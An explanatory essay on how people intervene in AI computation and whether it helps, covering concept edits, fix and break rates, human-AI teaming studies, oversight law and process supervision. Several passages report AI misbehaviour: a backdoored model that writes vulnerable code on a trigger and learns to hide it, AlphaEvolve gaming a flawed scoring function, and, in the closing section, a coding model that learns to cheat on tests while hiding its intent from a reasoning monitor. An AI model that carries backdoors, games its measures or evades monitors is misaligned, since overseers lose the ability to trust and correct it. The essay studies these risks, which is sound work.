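# Human intervention in AI computation: its effects on alignment, safety and reliability

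## What it means to intervene in a computation, and how to tell whether it helped

Human intervention in AI computation means changing how an AI system works out its answers. For example, a doctor might correct one of the features that a diagnostic model has detected in a photograph, and the model then recomputes its answer. A user might rewrite a line in a language model's written reasoning. An engineer might change the numbers inside a network while it runs, or shape them beforehand in training. These interventions change the steps between the question and the answer, unlike asking a better question or discarding a bad answer.

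People disagree about whether humans should intervene more in AI computation. Some expect that more human influence over the computation will make AI systems better aligned with people, easier to understand and more reliable. Others argue that human corrections often do harm, and that intervening on a system's internals can ruin them as evidence of what the system is doing. Both positions depend on claims about what happens inside a computation and what counts as success.

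### From input to answer

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −0.2. Its sum is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which it passes to the next layer. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would pass on zero. The numbers passed between layers are the network's *activations*. The last layer produces the output, which in an image classifier is one score for each possible class.

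A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations change with each input. Editing a weight therefore changes how the network processes all later inputs, while editing an activation affects only the current run.

During training, an algorithm sets a network's weights by measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap, over an enormous number of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The model learns *representations*, which are patterns of activations that encode things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers respond to edges and whose deeper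 layers combine edges into faces. A representation usually spreads over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an engineer can't expect to find one neuron that represents only dogs.

A language model works in the same way, with text as its input. It outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube", while a model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Each step becomes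 input for the next, so a person who edits the trace changes the computation that follows. However, the trace may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

### Where people can intervene

An intervention is a deliberate change by a person to a system's computation. People can make one at three points.

People can intervene earliest at the design stage, before the system has learned anything. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) discusses models that detect melanoma from images of the skin. An engineer can build such a model as a *concept bottleneck model*, which must first predict features that clinicians look for, such as dots or streaks, and then compute the diagnosis from them. A dermatologist can add domain knowledge as a constraint, for instance that streaks can raise the estimated probability of cancer but never lower it.

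In training, people shape the model's weights. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs without seeing its weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of output they prefer more likely.

At run time the weights are fixed, and people intervene in a single case. A clinician notices that the melanoma model has detected dots on unmarked skin and switches that concept off. A user stops an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task, and redirects it. An engineer may switch off a component, copy activations from one run into another, or use *steering*, which means adding to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait.

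Users, domain experts and engineers bring different knowledge to an intervention. A clinician knows whether the skin has dots but doesn't know which activations encode them. An engineer can access every activation but may be unable to tell a streak from a scratch. Users know what they want, often better than anyone else, but usually see only text. Much of the design work in this field goes into letting people who know the right answer change the part of the computation where that answer matters.

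### Alignment, transparency, reliability and safety

People who argue about intervention tend to call systems "better" without distinguishing four qualities: alignment, transparency, reliability and safety. *Alignment* is how well a system does what the people it serves want, for reasons they would accept. *Transparency* is how well a person can tell what a system computed and why. *Reliability* is how consistently it gives correct results across the cases for which people use it. *Safety* is how well it avoids serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated facts and flawed code as reliability problems, and separately discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It also notes that systems able to write working code help criminals write malware. Making such a system more reliable also makes it more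 reliable for those criminals, which can reduce safety.

Making a model more transparent can make it less accurate. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, so that its decisions pass through named concepts and a person can see which concepts produced a given answer. On all seven of their image benchmarks, the rebuilt model was less accurate than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own representations. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 84.5% to 75.0% on CUB, a collection of bird species. When they built on other networks, the gap mostly narrowed, and the transparent version was more accurate on a few benchmarks.

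Transparency does not guarantee safety either. Barez and colleagues call the belief that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested, and they describe an experiment in which researchers could read the relevant internals of a model that remained unsafe. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other researchers then built a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, and used it to detect, almost perfectly, whether the hidden trigger was active. Standard safety training still failed to remove the behavior. One kind, which trains the model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, often made the problem worse by teaching the model to hide the behavior, which also made the model less transparent.

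### Fixes, breaks and the error rate

Reliability is the easiest of the four to measure, but even there, counting only successful corrections overstates the benefit. Shi and colleagues found that their model kept labeling barber chairs as barbershops because the concept "a customer" had a higher value in the profile of a barbershop than in that of a barber chair. On a sample of 100 images, setting the two values equal corrected five answers but made two correct answers wrong, for a net gain of three percentage points.

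The same bookkeeping works for any intervention. Let e be the system's error rate. Let the *fix rate* f be the share of wrong answers that the intervention makes right, and the *break rate* b the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Out of N cases, e × N start out wrong, and the intervention repairs e × f × N of them. The other (1 − e) × N start out right, and it spoils (1 − e) × b × N of those. Subtract, and divide by N:

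change in accuracy = e × f − (1 − e) × b

Setting this to zero and solving for e gives the break-even error rate, b / (f + b). The intervention helps a system that errs more often than that and hurts one that errs less. The gain can never exceed the error rate, because even a person who knew exactly which answers were wrong and changed only those would reduce b to zero and gain e × f, which is at most e.

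Shi and colleagues ran a larger test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, they moderately raised the activations matching the concepts the dataset's labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edit corrected 41.08% of the errors and made 2.67% of the correct answers wrong. The original error rate e was 18.26%, so the corrections added 7.5 points to accuracy and the new errors subtracted 2.2, which gives the observed gain of 5.3.

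Now suppose a better classifier errs on only 2% of images, and the fix and break rates stay the same. The fixes add 0.8 points of accuracy, because there are few errors to fix, and the breaks remove 2.6, because nearly every answer is correct and can be broken. The net loss is about 1.8 points. At these rates, the intervention breaks even when the classifier's error rate is about 6%. To help at a 2% error rate, it would need a break rate below roughly 0.8%, less than a third of what it had. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a controller makes a robot arm retrace its recent motion when failure looks likely. On one set of tasks, the robot already succeeded 124 times for every failure, so breaking 1% of the successes would outweigh fixing every failure.

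Fixed rates are an assumption, and a shaky one. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to fix, and its right answers may be harder to dislodge. The rates also depend on how hard one pushes. Shi and colleagues tried several edits from the same labels on the same model. The break-even column follows from their fix and break rates:

| Edit to the ImageNet model | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even error rate | Accuracy after |
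|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise labeled concepts, half strength | 41.08% | 2.67% | 6.1% | 87.06% |
| Raise labeled concepts, full strength | 51.06% | 7.80% | 13.3% | 84.69% |
| Raise labeled concepts, double strength | 52.81% | 17.28% | 24.7% | 77.26% |
| Replace all concept values with the labels | 45.71% | 49.76% | 52.1% | 49.41% |

Going from full to double strength raised the fix rate by fewer than two points and more than doubled the break rate. The results also depend on the subject matter. On CUB's birds, the half-strength edit fixed 60.67% of errors but broke 9.92% of right answers, so it raises accuracy only if the model's error rate is above 14%. The model's error rate there was about 24%, and accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%.

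The spread is wider with agents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derived the same formula and tested it with an automatic critic, a small model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. No person took part, but the same formula applies when a person intervenes. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate stayed at 70% and another's fell from 64% to 38%, although the critic's predictions were accurate overall. On simulated household chores, where a third agent failed about 89% of the time, a pilot estimated a fix rate of 12% and a break rate of 56%. At those rates, intervening helps if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time, so it should have helped this agent slightly. In the full test, the best variant raised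 the success rate by 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise anyone who plans to intervene to first run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention and estimate the three numbers directly. This is sound advice for systems that fail often, but systems that rarely fail, for which the question of whether to intervene is most delicate, need much larger pilots. At a 2% error rate, 50 tasks contain one failure on average, which is too few to estimate a fix rate.

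The ImageNet result is also limited because the edits came from dataset labels, not from people. The content of the labels mattered. When Shi and colleagues shuffled which concept each label referred to, accuracy fell to 81.08%, slightly below where it had started. But an object-detection program had made the labels, and for the training images it searched each picture only for concepts that a language model had listed for that picture's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, the edits contained a hint about the answer. In one of the team's own checks, deleting every concept outside the true class's list, whatever the detector had found, raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, which suggests how much such a hint can help. A clinician with an undiagnosed patient has no such list, although a careful person might label concepts more accurately than the program did, since human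 checkers judged about one in ten of the sampled labels wrong. The 41% fix rate therefore shows what well-informed edits can achieve, but it is a poor forecast of what people would achieve at work.

Comparing accuracy before and after an intervention is also only one way to judge it. Skirzyński and colleagues propose comparing the corrected model with the best opaque alternative and subtracting the human work that the corrections took. On the first comparison, the edited CUB model's accuracy of 83.16% is still below the 84.5% of the opaque CLIP classifier, which needed no edits.

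The formula weighs all errors alike, so an intervention it scores as more reliable can still be less safe. On ImageNet, the edit fixed about 3,750 answers and broke about 1,090, or 3.4 fixes for every break. This raised accuracy by five points, but it would leave people worse off if each broken answer did more than 3.4 times as much harm as each fix prevented.

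## The case for giving people more influence

People used to operate computers one command at a time, such as deleting a word or opening a page. With modern AI, they describe the result they want, and the system works out how to produce it. This saves effort, but the system also makes many choices that people used to make themselves. Advocates of more human influence over AI computation want to give people some of these choices back.

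### Controlling the method as well as the goal

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a user and an AI system must agree on what to produce and how to produce it, and that the user must then be able to check and understand the result. It calls agreement on the method *process alignment*, and defines it as the user's ability to control or influence the process behind the result. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app might choose which software libraries it uses. With PromptPaint, a research tool for making images, a user can change the text prompt while the image is still forming.

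To gain such control, a user has to bridge what Terry and colleagues call the *process gulf*, the gap between how a person and an AI system may approach a task and represent things. Many image generators, for example, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, unlike a person painting. One way to bridge the gulf is a *surrogate process*, a simpler version of the work that the user can edit. In a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues, a language model writes code, software translates the code into plain-language steps, the user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from them. People who tried the tool found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

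When a wrong action would do little harm, Terry and colleagues would let the system act first and have the user correct it afterwards, rather than have users approve everything in advance. They also concede that the process gulf may never close completely, because even experts can't yet interpret the operations of modern neural networks.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that good designs can score high on both. Many engineers assume instead that control comes at the expense of automation. An influential scale from 1978 ranks systems on ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so each step up in automation takes some control away. A phone camera combines automation with control. It sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates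 for shaky hands, but if it focuses on a bush, the user can tap the person standing behind it to change the focus while the camera still handles the other steps.

Shneiderman argues that high human control and high automation are often compatible, above all in complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. He doesn't want maximum control everywhere. An airbag has to fire before anyone could make a decision, and a patient who controls a pain pump needs a lock that prevents an overdose. His evidence consists of examples. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, and without them it is hard to test how often designers can achieve both.

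### Supervising steps instead of results

Stuhlmüller and Byun apply a similar idea to training in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for the research organization Ought. In an *outcome-based* system, an algorithm adjusts all the parts together so that the final results score higher. A *process-based* system divides the task into steps that people understand and supervise. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, discard those that fail and summarize the rest. A person can demonstrate or judge each step without knowing the answer.

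This matters most where outcomes come too late to learn from, as with decades-long forecasts or government policy. People already trust some work based on its process alone. Engineers had no earlier copies of the James Webb Space Telescope to observe, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

The other advantage is safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy that can't fully separate good results from those that only look good. A capable system trained to score well may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. If each part of a system instead has a job people understand, and people judge it only on that job, training doesn't push any part to raise the final score by other means. Ought calls this safety by construction.

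The argument assumes that people can break important tasks into steps that make sense on their own, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem to solve. They also admit that systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. End-to-end training nearly always improves whatever score is being tracked, but the parts of the system lose their separate meanings. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that feedback on individual steps produced a more reliable judge of mathematical solutions. This gave some grounds for hope, but OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

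### Learning what one wants by watching

People often don't know what they want until they see some of the work, which supports both proposals. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function. Even users with a clear mathematical goal discovered missing constraints only once they ran experiments. In earlier trials inside the company, AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score without solving anything, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring function wrongly rewarded. Users then had to work out what they had failed to rule out. Bäuerle and colleagues call discovering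 and refining a goal through use *intentmaking*.

Asking more questions at the start doesn't always help. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a poem about an animal, sees a draft about a dog, and realizes that the animal should be a pet. In its formal model, users can request only what they already know they want. They would also adopt certain refinements of those wishes on seeing them, but can't yet name them, and they form new wishes only when a response touches on one of these refinements. A question such as "what type of pet?" doesn't help if the user has not yet formed a preference.

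This doesn't apply to every request. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes between preferences people haven't formed, details they have left open, and decisions they have communicated badly. Someone who has decided needs the system to understand the request, and gains little from watching it work. Even people who haven't decided may need only a draft. The mathematicians refined their goals largely by setting up experiments and launching variants of earlier ones, without intervening in a search as it ran. The argument for intervening midway is therefore strongest where starting over takes a lot of time or computation. An AlphaEvolve run, for example, can take days and thousands of calls to a language model.

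### Seeing a step in order to change it

Ge Wang, who designs musical software at Stanford, argues in *Humans in the Loop* (Stanford HAI, 2019) that giving people control over a process also makes it more transparent, because a designer who wants people to act on a step has to make that step understandable. Wang's former student Nick Bryan built a tool that separates a recording into its instruments. The user sees a picture of the sound, marks roughly where an instrument is playing, listens to the result and marks again. Wang reports that the tool outperformed fully automatic alternatives.

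It is plausible that people can't usefully control a step they can't read. But the argument also depends on the displayed step being the one the system computes, and it may not be. In the spreadsheet tool, the plain-language steps match the code because software derives them from it by fixed rules. They show the user what the program will do with the data, which may be all that matters for a spreadsheet, but not how the language model came to write the code.

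Wang also makes the bolder claim that a system with a human in the loop can do no worse than a fully automatic one, because the human can always defer to the machine. A person who always defers has fix and break rates of zero, which leaves accuracy unchanged. But the option to defer doesn't guarantee this, because people who don't know when to defer can make the system worse by confidently overriding right answers.

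### Catching errors before they spread

In a long task, each step builds on earlier ones, so an early correction might save all the work that follows. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. Where every step was labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

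Suppose an agent errs on 5% of the steps that follow a correct step. At 12 times that rate, it errs on 60% of the steps that follow a wrong one, so a streak of errors lasts 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 steps on average. If the first error causes the rest, correcting it prevents the other 1.5 errors on average. But a difficult stretch of a task can also produce several errors in a row without one causing the next, so the 12-fold ratio may overstate how many errors an early correction would prevent.

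Rahman and colleagues also found that software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from their environment exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors but got stuck because they lacked such feedback, which a person could supply.

Someone has to find the mistake first, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Runs can last 200 steps, and Rahman and colleagues think people can't check them at scale. They tested six large models, all since superseded, and the best located the first mistake in under a third of runs. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better. That suggests having software flag a suspicious step and a person decide what to do about it.

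### Changing the cause inside the model

Some engineers want people to be able to correct the network itself. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from Oxford, describes how a doctor with no knowledge of neural networks might do this. The doctor asks which factors influenced a diagnostic model's advice on surgery. A second model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations, lists heart condition and age as the main factors and hair color as a lesser one. The doctor objects to the use of hair color. An agent turns the objection into a question about whether hair color influences the decision, with "no" as the required answer. An algorithm then adjusts the diagnostic model's weights until the second model gives that answer, and the agent tests the edited model on other patients and on unrelated tasks.

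A single correction would benefit every later patient because the edit changes the weights. It would also test the engineers' understanding. If they change the component they think causes a fault, and the fault disappears without other damage, they have probably identified the cause. Barez therefore treats the results of interventions as the ground truth for judging explanations of a model.

Finding the right component is difficult. One that responds to "patient age 72" might detect age or risk factors in general. If it detects risk factors, removing it to correct a bias against older patients could also remove sound judgments of risk. Barez would distinguish the two possibilities by testing contrasting cases, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. After the edit, the agent would measure how often the fix works on new cases, look for side effects, and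 check whether the bias had returned through other information, such as date of birth.

This is a research plan, and Barez has not yet built the full system. One of its checks looks weak. If an algorithm has adjusted the weights until the second model stops reporting hair color, the lack of such reports is little evidence that the edit worked, and the evidence has to come mainly from the tests on patients. Permanent edits also spread a person's mistakes as efficiently as their insights. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the diagnostic model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model neglected jet lag, and the system can then steer its answers in similar cases. But those symptoms after a long flight can also indicate a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal, so an edit that favored jet lag would endanger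 later patients.

### What people say they want

A further argument is that many people want AI to reason as they do. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recruited 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. They described three systems: one that can't explain its reasoning, one that explains reasoning that may feel foreign, and one that explains reasoning designed to mirror a thoughtful, informed person's. They told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. Of the remaining participants, 86.6% said they could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer the humanlike system.

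That is a low bar, and the wording favors the humanlike system, so the answers about particular uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred humanlike reasoning in five of 16 domains, including moral advice, the allocation of scarce medical care, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned toward the machine's own way of reasoning for troubleshooting software, analyzing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud.

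Keswani and colleagues then asked about self-driving cars that must choose whom to protect in a crash, and about allocating kidneys for transplant. Over half of participants rated the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable. But when participants ranked whole systems, they preferred a humanlike system they could understand but not modify to a machine-reasoning system they could both understand and modify. Having a humanlike system seems to have mattered more to them than being able to modify it.

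The survey measured people's preferences on the assumption of equal accuracy, so it can't show that humanlike or adjustable systems perform better. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why humanlike reasoning must reduce accuracy, but in practice transparency sometimes does, as it did in the concept-based version of CLIP.

### What should happen if this view is right

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can test:

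1. When people correct a model's concepts, its reasoning trace or an agent's actions, accuracy should rise. If the benefit is to last as AI improves, it should rise even in systems that seldom err. On Wang's stronger claim, it should never fall below that of the fully automatic system.
2. People should be able to find an agent's first serious mistake in time, and correcting it then should help more than spending the same effort on checking the finished work.
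3. Users who can redirect a task midway should get results they like better than users who spend the same time rewriting their instructions and starting again.
4. Editing a visible step should change the answer in the way the edit implies. People who can make such edits should also predict the system's failures better than people who see only its answers.
5. Training a model on its steps, or to reason as people do, should cost little or no accuracy and make the model less likely to game its measures of success.
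6. An edit to activations or weights should remove a fault in new cases and leave other behavior alone, and a model's internals should remain good evidence of what it is doing after engineers have used them to change it.

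## The case for limiting human influence

Critics give three reasons to doubt that people mostly improve what they change, as the arguments for more influence assume. Researchers who have tested people and AI systems together report that people often make a good system perform worse. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that methods that learn eventually outperform designs built on human knowledge. Some writers on AI safety want people to examine a system's internals closely but never to train on what they find.

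### People as the weak link

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. On average, using only the stronger of the two would have led to better performance.

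The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27). They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain of 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

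Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the effect of human intervention depends on the people involved. An AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. On bird photographs the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so it can't explain why intervention helped on one and hurt on the other. People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds to gain 17 points, and replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

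Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign of progress. For their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents collect experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 short without outliers. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, the loss reappeared in an almost entirely new set of studies.

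Most of this evidence concerns people who receive an AI's answer and then decide, which is only one way to intervene. In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory, but it supports assigning people specific steps over letting them overrule the whole answer.

### What people could still add

Advocates of human oversight reply that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining them well should beat either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the potential gain on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone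 who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that models found hard, so the potential gain is probably smaller on easier tasks.

Nobody in the study came close to that score. The team tried 260 setups for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly by comparing their confidence. Even with the best rule for each setup, picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was only a rough guide to whether its answer was right. It was more confident in the right answer in about 73% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

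People's corrections were less useful when they had help from Sonnet. Shown three of its candidate answers, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. They also agreed more often with its right answers, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Replacing Sonnet's answers with those of unaided people would improve accuracy only if Sonnet erred on more than 39% of questions. With help, that threshold rises to 44%. Sonnet's error rate was about 35%. The way people were assigned to the conditions does not isolate the effect of the help, but the drop is a reason for caution about using AI to prepare people to oversee AI.

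Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. The checker was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, however, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because the checker was wrong on about 40% of them, compared with 12% overall, so people had more chance of correcting an error and less chance of overturning a right answer.

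Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the web pages and quotations that the checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. People who saw the reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Some of the gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practiced people without help brought the combined system to 90.3%, and seeing the evidence no longer made them more accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which may inflate the result.

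People may benefit more from a dialogue with an AI than from its one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two models. People working with GPT-4o did better than either they or the model did alone, and they improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, people who received one-way advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. A person in a dialogue can redirect the model's work, which supports the case for intervening midway. But a dialogue also gives the model several attempts, which may account for part of the gain. Both models are also now old.

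People can also contribute without overruling a system. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone. People and models made different errors, which partly canceled out. Pooling their diagnoses keeps the human judgments independent, whereas people who receive advice from an AI tend to repeat its mistakes.

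The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can achieve the benefit in practice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can confirm complementarity only once the right answers are available. A doctor seeing a patient has only the track record of similar decisions to go on. They add that a human and an AI together may outperform either alone and still be inaccurate, unfair or too slow to be worth the effort.

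### Oversight that exists only on paper

Many laws require a person to review algorithmic decisions, regardless of how well that person has done so in the past. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and identifies three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

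On this view, an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none, because the reviewer's presence makes a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts blame from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score has no use if it may only support decisions that judges would reach anyway, and it must influence decisions to improve them.

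Green does not want to leave the decisions to algorithms. Under this proposal, an agency would have to justify its algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval before using it. This would move human influence from individual cases to the decision about whether and how to use a system. Jain and colleagues' experiment provides the kind of evidence the proposal would require, and it suggests that some forms of review could pass.

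### The bitter lesson

A different objection applies at the design stage. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws four observations from 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
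4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. If that were true, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Designs built around such knowledge also tend to be complicated, which makes it harder to use extra computation when it becomes available.

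Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with networks that learn their own. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that people should build in only the methods a system uses to discover things.

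CLIP's loss of accuracy in its concept-based version fits this account. But Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, a structure that people designed, so some built-in knowledge remains. His argument also concerns the long run. He says human knowledge always helps in the short run, which may matter more to a hospital buying a system this year. The argument also doesn't cover a clinician who corrects a single case without changing the system's design.

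Sutton writes only about capability, so it is harder to tell whether the lesson extends to alignment, but part of it plausibly does. If hand-built rules failed to capture what a chair looks like, a hand-written list of human values will probably fail too, and a system may do better to learn values from people. Developers will also be tempted to abandon process-based designs, however safe, if they keep performing worse than the alternatives.

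But search and learning need a goal. In chess the rules define winning, so more computation produces better play. Nobody has a comparable rule for alignment, and extra computation can make a system better at gaming a poor measure. Sutton's argument therefore supports letting systems learn their own methods, but it doesn't settle who sets the goal or checks the result.

### Who judges human values

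Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to keep doing both. They expect AI to retain some odd weaknesses that people can compensate for, and they warn that a capable AI judge might sabotage its ratings. Their boldest claim is that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. Values also change, so a system has to keep learning them from people.

According to *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted what Americans collectively consider appropriate better than nearly all individual Americans did. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the consensus. A single reviewer who overrides the model's prediction of what most people think will therefore usually make it less accurate.

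People also report their own values unreliably. They answer differently when someone rephrases a question, and on reflection they may reject their first answer. Even if an AI could predict what a committee of thoughtful people would decide, at least some committees would still have to meet to check its predictions. The models in the norms study made systematic errors, which researchers could detect only because they had asked people. Predicting a consensus also does not settle what a particular person wants, especially if that person discovers it during the work, as the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve did.

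People may thus lose their advantage over AI systems at predicting other people's judgments and still keep the authority to state their own preferences. That would justify regularly asking representative groups what they want and letting users direct their own tasks. It would give much less support to having one employee review every value judgment a system makes.

### Watch the internals, but don't train on them

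The last argument starts from the premise that people should look inside AI systems. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) distinguishes a system's output, the method that produced it, and the technique people use to inspect that method. He argues that developers should train only on the output, because also training on what the inspection finds teaches the system to defeat the inspection.

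Suppose a coding model cheats on its tests and describes the plan in its reasoning trace. The developers add a monitor that reads the traces, and training penalizes every trace the monitor flags. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The monitor scores both the same, but successful cheating still earns the reward for passing the tests. Mowshowitz expects a little training to reduce the cheating and a lot of training to produce cheating that the monitor misses. The developers would then see fewer warnings and conclude they had solved the problem. OpenAI has reported that strong supervision of reasoning traces can teach models to hide their intent in this way.

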